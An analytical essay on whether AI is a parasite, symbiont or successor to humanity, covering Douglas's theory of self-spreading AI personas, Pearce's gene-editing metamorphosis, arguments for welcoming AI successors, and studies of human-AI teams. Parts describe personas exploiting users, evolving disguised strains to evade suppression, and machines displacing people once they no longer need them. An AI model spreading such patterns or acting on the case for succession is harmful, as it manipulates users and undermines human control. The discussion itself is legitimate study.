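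A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that the users may believe they are helping sentient beings in a precarious position, which would make this misguided altruism rather than parasitism. It could be both, since biologists call the cuckoo a parasite even though a reed warbler feeding a young cuckoo behaves just as it would towards its own chick. The harm to the warbler is easy to see because the cuckoo chick pushes the warbler's eggs out of the nest, but the harm to someone who spends an hour a day on a chatbot's manifestos is much less obvious.

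In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas tries to derive predictions from the comparison. He argues that the parasite is the pattern of text and ideas that passes between people and models, and that the persona is only a symptom, like a cough. A persona could therefore sincerely want the best for its user while belonging to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people. If so, people can't judge how dangerous a pattern is by how kind its personas seem.

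Douglas expects the harm to depend on how a pattern spreads:

- **Through a long private relationship.** The pattern needs a user who keeps coming back, so it should do little harm and may even help.
- **Through users who recruit others.** They have to stay well enough to post, but for a shorter time. A user's breakdown might even attract attention and help the pattern spread.
- **Through training data.** Once a user has uploaded the text, the pattern no longer needs that person, so it can be much more harmful.
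- **From one AI to another.** People play no part in the spread, so nothing selects against harm to them, though nothing necessarily selects for it either.

This is the trade-off model applied to text. The training-data route resembles the table's last column, in which the host's death makes no difference. Text lasts for years, but that alone would not favour harmful patterns, for the same reason that durability alone does not favour deadly germs. The outcome depends on whether a user who comes to harm still uploads as much as one who stays well.

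Selection also needs time. If developers train new models on fresh web text every six months, a pattern that spreads through training data would have had only three generations between April 2025 and October 2026, too few for much adaptation. Patterns that spread from person to person can go through a generation in days, but people who edit a seed before passing it on may be improving it deliberately, as breeders do.

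Alternatively, there may be hardly any selection. A model trained to please its users may produce mystical talk for anyone who likes it, so many users could get similar personas without passing them to one another. The surge in April 2025 fits this explanation at least as well as it fits contagion, particularly if a single update caused it.

Douglas proposes a test to decide between them. If the patterns are parasites under strong selection, they should split into distinct strains, such as one suited to long private conversations and another to recruiting on Reddit, and AI companies' attempts to suppress them should lead to better-disguised versions within months. If the personas still look much alike in late 2026, he will count that as evidence against strong selection. He also admits that ideas recombine far more freely than genes, that AI systems may plan in a way tapeworms cannot, and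 that people control the models the patterns live in.

### Which is the parasite?

The philosopher of religion Mark C. Taylor applies the comparison to technology as a whole. In his October 2023 essay *After The Human*, he writes that people and technologies are "bound together as parasite/host" and that neither can exist without the other. He expects whatever comes after humanity to be a product of their symbiosis. He has a personal reason for seeing technology this way, because he has type 1 diabetes and depends on an AI-controlled device that he wears on his belt.

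The blog post *The next stage in human evolution?* quotes the writer Alan Jacobs, who asked which is the parasite and which the host, people or technology. He rightly found the question's omission odd. Taylor's description also does not fit parasitism well. People do perfectly well without head lice, whereas Taylor says that people and technology both depend on their relationship. Biologists would call that a mutualism in which neither partner can live alone. Taylor's insulin device helps its user, so it is odd to call either the device or the user a parasite.

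The blog post has a more useful version of Jacobs's question about journalism. AI can help a journalist with research and writing, or the journalist can end up checking facts for the AI. The same person and program could be involved in both cases, but the person's role is very different.

The choice of word also affects people's judgement before they look at the evidence. Gullestad, in *Parasite*, observes that the word "parasite" brings to mind lice and tapeworms that take from others and give nothing back, and he connects it with marking people as not belonging. Calling AI a parasite suggests that it should be removed, while calling it a symbiotic partner suggests that it should stay.

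People still supply AI's energy, repair its hardware and, outside a few tests, make its copies. In this respect AI depends on people as much as a head louse does, which gives a clear answer, for now, to part of Jacobs's question.

People depend much less on AI. They depend heavily on technology in general, and an article on Science 2.0 points out that most of us no longer have our ancestors' skills for surviving without it. But people lived without modern AI until a few years ago and could do so again, though some companies would struggle. New Books Network's *Edward Ashford Lee, "The Coevolution"* summarises the engineer Edward Lee's view that people and digital systems already depend on each other and will probably continue to evolve together. That is true of digital systems as a whole, since hospitals and banks could hardly work without them, and it may become true of AI.

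### Who pays the cost

A parasite depends on its host, as gut bacteria depend on us, but it also leaves the host worse off. Testing for that harm means comparing the host's condition with what it would have been without the parasite. Turney could do this exactly, by growing each part of a fused pattern alone and seeing whether it grew more or less than it had in the fused pattern. He notes that biologists can rarely do the same, because removing one partner often harms the other.

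People who want to judge AI have the same difficulty. Suppose a company has replaced its accountants with an AI system and would go bankrupt if somebody switched the system off. To tell whether the company gained by adopting the system, we would need to know how it would be doing if it never had, which nobody can observe. Its dependence doesn't prove that it gained, just as withdrawal symptoms don't prove that a drug is good for an addict. If all its rivals adopted AI too, they may all now depend on it without any of them earning more.

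People also have separate interests, unlike the parts of a caterpillar being eaten by a wasp larva, so an AI system can benefit some people while harming others. If it earns its owners 50 and saves their customers 50 while costing workers 60 in lost wages, people as a whole gain 40. The system is then a mutualist for humanity as a whole but a parasite for the workers. Taxes could compensate the workers and leave everyone better off, but nothing in the relationship between people and machines ensures this.

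In such a case the owners receive much of what the workers lose, so the machine may be only a means for some people to live at the expense of others. Calling a phone a parasite raised the same difficulty. As long as AI systems do not use what they take to maintain or copy themselves, the beneficiaries are the people who own them. But owners spend some of their profits on more chips and larger models, so an AI lineage grows whether or not it counts as the beneficiary.

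### Machines that maintain themselves

An optimistic inference from the biology is that AI will not destroy the people it depends on. This inference is quite strong at present, because an AI system that ruined the economy would soon have no electricity, and one capable of planning would predict this. Kulveit and colleagues appeal to the same kind of restraint when they argue that institutions look after people partly because they need people's work.

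Biology supports the inference less than it seems to, though. Parasites became restrained through selection across many hosts, not through foresight. Strains that killed their hosts too quickly died out with them, while milder strains survived in other hosts. The same process could restrain AI products, because they have millions of customers and a product that bankrupts them will lose sales to one that does not. But there is only one civilisation, so if a system destroyed it and itself, no milder system would survive elsewhere to take its place. Restraint at that level would have to come from people or from the system's own foresight.

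If machines can meet Moravec's condition and build, repair, mine and generate power without people, the host's death makes no difference in the trade-off model and the penalty for harm disappears. Such machines would not necessarily harm people, because the lack of a penalty does not give them a motive, and an organism that no longer needs a host no longer needs to feed on one. If they did destroy us, it would be as competitors for land and energy, or through the side effects of their industry.

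Machines that survived swallowing their host would no longer be parasites, since a parasite that swallows its only host dies unless it has already found another way to live. Pearce's image combines two periods, one in which machines live off people and one in which they no longer need them. A wasp that eats its way out of a caterpillar goes through a similar change, but it will need more caterpillars for its young, whereas self-maintaining machines would need nothing more from us. The comparison with parasites is therefore reassuring mainly about the present, and it is least useful for understanding the later period that people fear.

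The change could be gradual. Machines might do nearly all the work while still depending on a few hundred thousand people who run mines, power stations and chip factories. Anyone who relied on the machines would lose a lot by harming those people, but very little by harming the rest of humanity. AI would still need people, but that need would protect hardly anyone. This scenario is hypothetical, but the conclusion follows from what dependence means.

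Jacobs's question would also have a different answer in that world. Most people would live on what the machines produced and give little in return, like the aphid in Butler's treatise. They would be the parasites, in the biologist's sense, if supporting them left the machines or their owners worse off. Lice do not depend on our goodwill, because they can hold on to our hair. People would need a comparable hold on the machines, such as a legal claim to what the machines produce and the power to enforce it.

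## Pearce's argument for symbiosis followed by metamorphosis

Pearce thinks people will use intelligent machines to rebuild themselves, so he does not expect them to become dependent on machines that have surpassed them. Genes affect how well people learn, how they feel and how long they live. He expects AI tools to help people predict the effects of changing those genes, so people will edit their own DNA. With better brains, they will build better tools, including better AI, and use them to edit themselves again. Meanwhile, they will implant chips with digital intelligence that supply facts and calculations on demand.

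People would then drive the intelligence explosion instead of watching it. Pearce adds that the contrast between "biological" and "artificial" intelligence may break down, since human biology will become more and more synthetic. After enough rounds, there would be no purely biological lineage left for the machines to replace.

This is Good's loop of self-improvement with people inside it. The hardest step is from better tools to better brains, as one of Pearce's own examples shows. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor that the brain uses in learning. The mice learned faster, but they also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who makes the same change and then adds a variant of another gene, SCN9A, to dull the pain. But people whose SCN9A does not work at all feel no pain and often injure themselves without noticing,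 so each correction may require another. Twenty optional edits allow 2^20 combinations, or about a million.

Pearce expects computer models to search through combinations of edits before anybody tries them. But an AI that could predict how hundreds of edits would change a human mind would be extraordinarily capable, and its makers could probably use it to improve AI as well. The tools that would speed up the human self-improvement Pearce describes would therefore also help AI improve itself faster without people.

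### Why the argument relies on editing adults

Pearce partly accepts that people change too slowly to keep up with software. He writes that gains made through the germline would build up over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years".

A rough calculation for embryo selection supports him. Suppose that a couple choose among several embryos by a genetic score that explains a share R² of the differences in IQ between people. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is about

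gain = m × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. The number m is how many standard deviations above the average embryo the best one is likely to be, which is 1.42 for eight embryos. The division by 2 accounts for siblings differing less in their genes than strangers do. If R² is 10%, the gain is about 4.8 points. Even if everybody did this and the gains kept adding up, the average would rise by 48 points over ten generations, or 250 years. De Garis imagined a gap of more than 100 points between a parent and a designed child.

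Pearce therefore expects the faster change to come from editing the cells of living adults (somatic editing). This would not require a new generation, and if medicine can stop ageing, the same person could be edited many times. He thinks "biohackers" will start with single genes, move on to clusters and eventually rewrite hundreds, mostly later this century.

The time needed for testing is a serious obstacle. Pearce says that proper trials of genetic enhancements would take decades, because people live so long, and might be impossible, because everyone except an identical twin is genetically unique. *Build-A-Baby*, from Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, describes a current gene-editing trial in which researchers will follow the first participants for 15 years. Pearce expects enthusiasts to skip official trials and experiment on themselves with shared, open-source tools. But they would not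 find out any sooner whether an edit causes harm after twenty years.

Suppose that each round of editing makes a person 10% more capable and takes five years, including the time to learn whether it worked. After fifty years she is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as capable. A developer who improves an AI system by the same 10% every six months makes it 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000, times as capable over the same period. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure capability this precisely, but they show how much the result depends on the length of a round. Putting the AI into her body would let her share its gains, but the AI would then be responsible for most of the improvement.

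Editing adults also bypasses biological evolution. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients who receive gene-editing treatments can still pass the faulty gene on to their children. In the Price equation, such an edit makes no difference unless it affects how many children the patient has. Somatic editing may be faster than germline editing, but every generation would have to repeat it, and Pearce wonders whether generations will continue once people stop ageing. If somatic editing makes his forecast come true sooner, biological evolution will have played a smaller part in it.

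### Gene editing and embryo selection in 2025 and 2026

In June 2012, Pearce predicted in *Is Humanity Accelerating Towards… Apocalypse?* that AI and gene-writing software would "shortly" let people edit themselves in accelerating cycles. Doctors can now edit the genes of living patients, but they do it to correct faults that cause disease. In 2025 they gave a baby with a potentially fatal disorder editing molecules made for that child alone. The Irish Times describes the case as a cure in *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026). The molecules were base editors, which change a single letter of DNA without the older CRISPR method's step of cutting both strands and leaving the cell to repair the break.

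Pearce's forecast depends above all on editing the brain. According to the Czech Television (ČT24) report *Čeští vědci prozkoumali možnosti genetické úpravy lidských embryí*, Chinese scientists used viruses to treat a six-year-old girl with a genetic fault that had delayed her development. It was the first such therapy aimed at the brain, and it needed to change only one letter of DNA in her neurons. She died from its effects seven days later. Her death became public only when the journal *Science* and the website Retraction Watch investigated in the summer of 2026. One death does not show that the method can never work, but Pearce's biohackers would have to make many changes in the brains of healthy adults, who have much less to gain than a sick child.

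Embryo editing is still confined to the laboratory. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and he went to prison for three years. Dozens of countries, including the United States, forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The method is improving. ČT24 describes a study in *Nature* that compared base editing, which damages one strand of DNA, with the CRISPR method, which breaks both. It found that early human embryos cope well with damage to one strand but repair double breaks much less reliably, which favours base editing.

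Undark (2026) names three American start-ups that had considered using edited embryos in pregnancies. Two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, soon closed because of lack of money and internal conflict, according to a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. The third, Preventive, had raised about $30 million by November 2025 and was looking at countries that allow the research, such as the United Arab Emirates, according to Business Standard (2025).

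Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a visit to its New York laboratory, where scientists test gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. They also test editors that AI helped to design, but so far only on other kinds of cells. This is a modest example of AI helping people to edit genomes, as Pearce expected. But Tie wants to prevent inherited disease, and TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* reports that she rules out editing for higher intelligence. Without such editing, Pearce's loop lacks the more intelligent toolmakers it needs to continue.

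Most couples who might pass on a disease can already avoid it by testing their embryos and choosing a healthy one. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely therefore thinks that editing would help very few people. Selection is also limited by how many embryos a couple has. TecnoAndroid describes a couple in California who had three cycles of fertility treatment because the husband carries a gene for a nerve disease. They obtained eight embryos with normal chromosomes, only three of which lacked the gene. If they also wanted to select for IQ, they would be choosing among three embryos instead of eight, and the expected gain in the calculation above would fall from 4.8 points to 2.8.

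Pearce has become less hopeful about timing. Looking back on thirty years of his forecasts in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), he said that the "reproductive revolution is stalled" and that routine gene therapy to improve people's mood was "decades away at best". He also admitted that recent progress in AI had surprised him. None of this refutes him, since he placed most of the changes later this century. But his argument depends on human biology improving along with AI, and so far AI has moved faster than he expected and biology more slowly.

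### The binding premise

Pearce has another reason for thinking that machines will not leave people behind. He believes that digital computers, however fast they become, cannot have minds.

When a red ball rolls past, different parts of the brain respond to its colour, its edges and its movement, yet we see one ball. Neuroscientists call the question of how this happens the binding problem. Binding can fail after brain damage, as in people with simultanagnosia, who can see only one object at a time. Pearce thinks that a mind exists only where something binds its experiences, and that an ordinary digital computer can never bind them.

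In the interview with Joy, Pearce supports this with a thought experiment in which every 1 and 0 in a computer is replaced with a tiny speck of experience and the computer runs the same program as before. He says the result is many specks and not a mind, however fast and complicated the program is. The same reasoning seems to rule out minds in brains, because neurons are separate cells. Pearce accepts this and concludes that the textbook account of the brain must be incomplete. He proposes that the brain relies on quantum coherence, in which many particles share a single physical state.

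The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the warmth of the brain would destroy large-scale states of this kind within about 10^-13 seconds. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, which is ten billion times as long. Pearce cites the calculation and suggests that the brain runs through a very rapid series of such states. He wrote in 2012 that this was "not a mainstream view", and he still called it a "minority view" in 2025. He has proposed testing it by looking for traces of quantum interference in nervous tissue.

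Pearce is right that nobody can yet explain how separate neurons produce a unified experience, but every theory has this gap, so it gives no special support to his. Even if the brain contained large quantum states, someone would still have to explain why being in a single physical state feels like seeing a ball.

The premise also has to connect consciousness with ability. Pearce argues that a "full-spectrum" superintelligence must be able to bind its experiences into one world, have a unified self, understand other minds, tell what matters from what does not, explore many different kinds of consciousness, and reason by rules and patterns. He thinks reasoning is the only one of these six abilities that faster computers clearly improve.

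That was easier to believe in 2012, when Pearce could point out that a bumblebee navigated open country better than the Pentagon's most advanced robot. Bees still do remarkable things with very small brains, but driverless taxis now carry passengers through busy cities, and language models can work out what one character in a story believes about another. Either computers can bind experience, or these abilities do not require such binding.

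Pearce argues that consciousness must do something, because otherwise we could not talk about it. This is a good argument against the idea that our experiences have no effects, but it does not show that only a conscious system can produce the same results. Pearce himself holds that language models are not conscious, yet they write fluently about pain and colour because they have learned from people who feel and see.

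### Whether a dangerous AI has to be conscious

Pearce thought that a rogue AI would be "vulnerable to the low cunning of Machiavellian apes", meaning humans, because a machine without experience could not understand people from the inside. To predict us exactly, he argued, it would have to calculate the behaviour of every atom in our brains, which would take longer than the age of the universe.

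But nobody predicts people that way. Pearce himself says that you don't need a theory of the mind to predict that Fred will walk to the bus stop again today. Language models learn to predict human writing from examples of it, and fraudsters succeed by knowing a few reliable facts about what people fall for. So an AI would not need to understand us perfectly to defeat us.

Yudkowsky's argument does not require a conscious machine either, and Pearce accepts the main point. Pearce describes a machine that turns all the matter it can reach into something else "without the slightest insight" into what it is doing, and he warns against underestimating what he calls zombies, systems that act intelligently but feel nothing. He also says it is probably safest to be agnostic about whether robots will match our understanding of other minds. By 2025 he was more confident and told Joy that there would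 be "no zombie putsch", but he gave no new reason.

The binding premise therefore does little to show that machines will not replace people, but it matters more to how bad their replacement would be. If Pearce is right about consciousness, a world that machines had taken over would contain nobody who could enjoy it, however intelligent the machines were.

### What makes a successor a descendant

Pearce hopes that humanity's successors will also be our descendants. In ordinary families, an unbroken chain of parents and children makes someone a descendant, however few genes they share with their ancestor. A child gets half of its genes from each parent, a grandchild gets about a quarter from each grandparent, and a descendant ten generations on gets about 1/2^10, or a tenth of one per cent, from each ancestor. People are still descended from ancestors that far back, even though they carry no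 DNA from many of them.

If people edited their genomes, each child would still have parents, but distant descendants might have almost nothing in common with us. Suppose that each generation rewrites a random 1% of its genome. After 100 generations 37% of the original genome would survive (0.99^100), and after 500 generations less than 1%. Pearce accepts this. He sees little reason to think that people who have re-engineered themselves for thousands of years would share our kinds of experience or our concepts, and says that perhaps only a descendant of our mathematical physics will survive. A language model trained on our jokes and quarrels might resemble us more than those people would.

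A person might also change completely without anyone being born. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. She keeps her memories and habits, and no single replacement seems to make a difference. People who think a mind depends only on how its parts work together will say she survives. Pearce suspects that the chemistry of living cells matters, so he would expect her unified experience to disappear at some point. She would still say she felt fine if the chips really did behave like neurons. If no chip can do that, her behaviour would change, which would give the surgeons some warning.

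Uploading means scanning a brain and running a copy of its mind on a computer. If the scan leaves the brain intact, there are two people with the same memories, and the original person has no reason to think she has moved to the computer. If the scan destroys her brain, the copy is just as accurate, but it seems strange that her survival should depend on what happens to the original brain. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like these that continuity of memory and character matters more than strict identity. Pearce rules out uploading because, on his theory, the copy would feel nothing.

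An AI that learns from human writing does not continue any particular person's life. Adoption offers some support for Moravec's idea that such machines are our "mind children", since adopted children inherit no genes from their new parents but still belong to the family. But adoptive parents agree to adopt, while most of the people whose writing was used to train today's models never agreed to have a successor.

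| Successor | Unbroken chain of parents and children | Keeps one person's memories | Conscious, on Pearce's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary great-grandchild | Yes | No | Yes |
| Heavily edited descendant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with chips for neurons | No births involved | Yes | No |
| Uploaded mind | No | Yes | No |
| AI trained on human writing | No | No | No |

Without Pearce's theory, the last column would contain three question marks, and the case for preferring edited descendants would depend much more on the chain of births. It is not obvious why that chain should matter so much by itself. Most parents would care more about whether their distant successors were happy, decent and interested in some of the same things.

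### The end of Homo sapiens

Metamorphosis would also end the human species as it now exists. Pearce writes that humanity may want to grow up, and that "archaic humans" would then become extinct as small children do when they become adults. In 2025 he told Joy more bluntly that such people should be "reprogrammed or retired".

The comparison with children is misleading. A child who grows up is still the same individual and remembers being small, but the unedited members of a species die, and the species disappears if all the children who follow them are different. Pearce wants this change because he thinks that human nature, armed with modern weapons, is a greater danger than rogue AI. He estimates that men killed over 100 million people in the twentieth century.

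The blog post *they might turn me into a luddite at this rate* (2023) quotes a useful distinction between "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out for ever, and "final extinction", in which it also leaves no successors. Pearce's metamorphosis would be terminal but not final, and so would replacement by machines, if machines count as successors. Pearce and de Garis therefore both foresee a future without Homo sapiens, but they differ over who would come next and how the change would happen.

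Some people object to both futures. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* argues that the most neglected long-term goal is to make sure "that humanity remains human", and its targets include genetic engineering and tampering with brains as well as AI. Someone who holds this view would think that humanity also stops being human in Pearce's future, only more slowly.

Pearce also has to explain what happens to people who refuse enhancement. He expects many religious and traditional-minded people to reject it for themselves and their children, and he says that unedited genomes will persist indefinitely unless all prospective parents accept editing. So either unedited people go on living beside edited ones, which de Garis thought would lead to war, or somebody compels them to change. Children cannot consent to their genes, whether edited or not, and Pearce calls every act of reproduction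 an unpoliced genetic experiment, but this argument does not apply to adults who refuse enhancement for themselves.

### Whether people should welcome AI successors

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by reward, thinks people should look on their successors with pride. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no single authority governs humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. The successors might be AI or people augmented by AI, so his prediction includes Pearce's metamorphosis as one possibility. Sutton says that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas AI begins an age in which intelligent things design one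 another. He thinks we can choose whether to regard our successors as our offspring. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Matthew Barnett argues that future AI systems will probably have interests that matter morally, and that being made of silicon is no reason to count them for less. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* essay that uses that phrase for technologists with similar views.

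Calling AI our offspring does not settle whether we should hand over power to it. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether the successors would be conscious, be separate individuals, and care about art or philosophy. He then imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill us and take the Earth. We would be right to resist even if the aliens were more advanced and had hopes and dreams, because they would be violating our rights to life, liberty and property. Barnett's argument may show that we have duties towards AI systems that exist, but those duties do not include letting them replace us. Sutton's claim about power is also doubtful, since the most intelligent people do not run the world today.

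Alexander says he would be most willing to accept successors that did not want to replace us by force, and Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary. By that standard, metamorphosis is not necessarily better than replacement. If people freely chose to have fewer children and left the future to machines they admired, nobody would have wronged them. If edited people "retired" those who preferred to stay as they were, being descended from humans would not excuse it. Consent can also be hard to recognise. Parents who edit their children only because unedited people can no longer find work are choosing under competitive pressure, as Butler's machinists did when they bought machines to keep up with their rivals.

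## Whether a partnership between people and machines would last

Pearce expects symbiosis to lead to something else, and so did J. C. R. Licklider, the American psychologist who made the word popular among computer scientists. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) takes its example from the fig tree. A wasp pollinates the tree and its larvae feed inside the fig, so the tree cannot reproduce without the wasp and the wasp cannot eat without the tree. Licklider hoped people and computers would soon think together just as closely.

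In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his working hours. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, looking things up and plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours converting other people's measurements to a common scale, and then saw the answer in seconds. He thought a computer could do these chores, while people would set the goals, ask the questions, judge the results and deal with the rare cases that nobody had programmed for.

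Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. Rather than argue with enthusiasts for AI, he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

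He also described some automated systems of his day in which people were no longer partners and remained mainly to do the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He refused to call these systems symbiotic, because the people in them were there "more to help than to be helped". Such operators would lose their place once engineers automated those jobs too.

Figs and their wasps have depended on each other for roughly 75 million years. For a partnership between people and computers to last, something would need to bind them as firmly.

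### Amplification, merging and coevolution

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the idea in a 1993 talk at a NASA symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and thought it might come from computers alone or from people linked to computers. He called the second route intelligence amplification and thought it would be easier than pure AI because it starts with a mind that already works. He did not think it was safe, because people have inherited a taste for deadly competition and the first to be amplified might turn on everyone else.

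The American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast a complete merger of people and machines in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected machines to reach the human level by 2029 and merged minds to transform civilisation by 2045, and he kept both dates in a 2024 sequel. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* calls his calculations of the date obsolete, partly because nobody is close to simulating a human brain. That reason is weak, because AI has advanced a long way without such a simulation.

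Kurzweil's own reasoning raises a harder problem, because he expects the artificial part of a merged mind to grow exponentially while the biological part stays the same size. If the artificial part starts at 1% of the brain's capacity and doubles every year, it overtakes the brain after seven years and has 10,000 times its capacity after twenty. Kurzweil is content with this because he regards the whole as human, whereas de Garis drew the opposite conclusion from his grain-of-sugar example. In either case, the biological part survives only if the artificial part has a reason to keep it.

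The engineer Edward A. Lee argues in *The Coevolution* (2020) that people and digital systems are more likely to keep evolving together than people are to become obsolete. He sees engineers more as a source of mutations than as the top-down designers they like to think they are, because they alter existing programs and then users and markets determine which versions survive. The technology in turn changes people by changing what they learn and what work they do.

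Lee is right that the influence runs both ways, but coevolution does not have to be friendly or permanent. Predators and prey such as foxes and rabbits coevolve too. Many plants whose ancestors fed insects nectar in return for pollination have evolved to pollinate themselves, usually with smaller flowers. A plant that can pollinate itself gains little from making nectar for insects that may not come. Samson Acoca-Pidolle and colleagues have found signs of this change in field pansies near Paris. Today's pansies have flowers about 10% smaller and make about 20% less nectar than plants grown from seed collected a few decades ago, probably because insects have become scarce.

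### When the human part becomes a cost

A person who checks a machine's work can correct its mistakes, but she can also overrule it when it is right. Let a be the machine's accuracy, r the share of its errors that she corrects, and f the share of its right answers that she spoils. Together they are right this often:

a + (1 − a)r − af

A person who checks a machine's answers helps only if (1 − a)r is greater than af, where a is the share of answers the machine gets right, r is the share of its errors she corrects, and f is the share of its right answers she spoils. Suppose she corrects half of the errors. If the machine is right 73% of the time, she can spoil up to 18% of its right answers and still help. If it is right 99% of the time, she can spoil only about 0.5%. Helping a good machine therefore takes much better judgement than helping a poor one. It also takes more patience, because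 people become less vigilant when they see one accurate answer after another, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out.

She also takes time. Suppose a project needs 80 hours of work that a machine can do and 20 hours of human judgement. A machine that does its part in one hour cuts the total from 100 hours to 21, 95% of which is the human part. If a rival firm's machine can do the judging just as well and at the same speed, the rival finishes in an hour and a quarter. Each time the machines get faster, the person's 20 hours become longer relative to the time a machine would need. Hendrycks's argument about competition then applies, because a firm that keeps her for her own sake has to find customers who will wait.

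Economists' standard reply is comparative advantage. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals with a robot's help, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks, and the person gives up only one. If machine time is scarce, everyone gets more when the person cooks and the machine writes.

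The reply shows that there may always be something for people to do, but it doesn't show that the work will pay enough to live on. If the AI system and its robot cost one dollar an hour to run and cook ten meals in that time, nobody has to pay more than ten cents for a meal. A person who cooks one meal an hour would then earn at most ten cents an hour. A partnership on those terms would last only if people had another way to support themselves.

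People also decide what the work is for. A machine's greater accuracy does not qualify it to make that decision, because what people want is not simply a fact that machines know better. This is a good reason to keep people in charge, but not to keep many of them at work, since an owner can choose a goal and leave the machines to pursue it.

### Chess

In his 1993 talk, Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov tried this in León, Spain, in 1998, when he and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3 in a match in which each could consult a computer. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, so the computers had apparently cancelled much of his advantage in calculation.

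In 2005 a website held a chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Grandmasters with strong computers entered, but the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers. They were good at deciding which positions to examine and which program to trust. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

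For some years this was the favourite example of people who expected partnership to last. Chess programs then kept improving. The best now have ratings around 700 points above the best human players, and the rating system converts a gap of D points into an expected score for the weaker side:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

For a gap of 700, this gives an expected score of about 0.017 per game, or fewer than two points in 100 games. The figure is rough because people and programs earn their ratings against different opponents. Still, a player this much weaker will rarely be right to overrule the program.

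Correspondence chess still allows partnership. Players in its official world championship may use computers and have days for each move. Nearly all the games in recent finals were draws. The players may still contribute something, for instance by steering towards positions that programs misjudge, but this seldom changes the result. Few tournaments have set human–computer teams against today's best programs running alone, so there is less direct evidence that people have become useless than writers often suggest.

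Chess favours machines because the rules never change and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. It also shows how people can keep a place without being needed. A program on a phone plays much better than a grandmaster, but millions of people still watch grandmasters because they want to see people play. Human chess survives because its audience is human and pays for it.

### Experiments on people working with AI

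Researchers have since compared people, AI systems and the two together on many tasks besides chess. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations. A g of 0.5 means that one average is half a standard deviation higher than the other.

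People with AI did better than people alone (average g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments found both outcomes using the same design. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine. The people identifying birds could have reached 90%, by the formula above, if they corrected 80% of the AI's errors and changed about 6% of its right answers to wrong ones.

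These results are now out of date, because most of the AI in them was an older kind that could not write or hold a conversation. The same three researchers returned to the question in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
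| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last figure for 2026 comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The uncertainty ranges around −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, so nobody can tell from them whether people have become a greater hindrance. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated review. Still, the newer analysis drew on almost entirely different studies and found the same pattern.

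In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 about difficult cases scored only two percentage points higher than doctors who could not, a difference that may have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Access to GPT-4 was evidently not enough to make doctors adopt its better answers.

Part of the trouble may be how the experimenters arranged the work. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they warn that other features of those experiments might explain the difference. Licklider also imagined people and machines dividing the work rather than answering the same question. But a division of labour that works well in 2026 may no longer do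 so by 2028 if AI has become better at the human part.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, link a team's success to how often the partners make the same mistakes. If each partner is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 4% of the time. A perfect referee who settled their disagreements would then be right 96% of the time. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, both are wrong 16.8% of the time, and the same referee would be right only 83.2% of the time.

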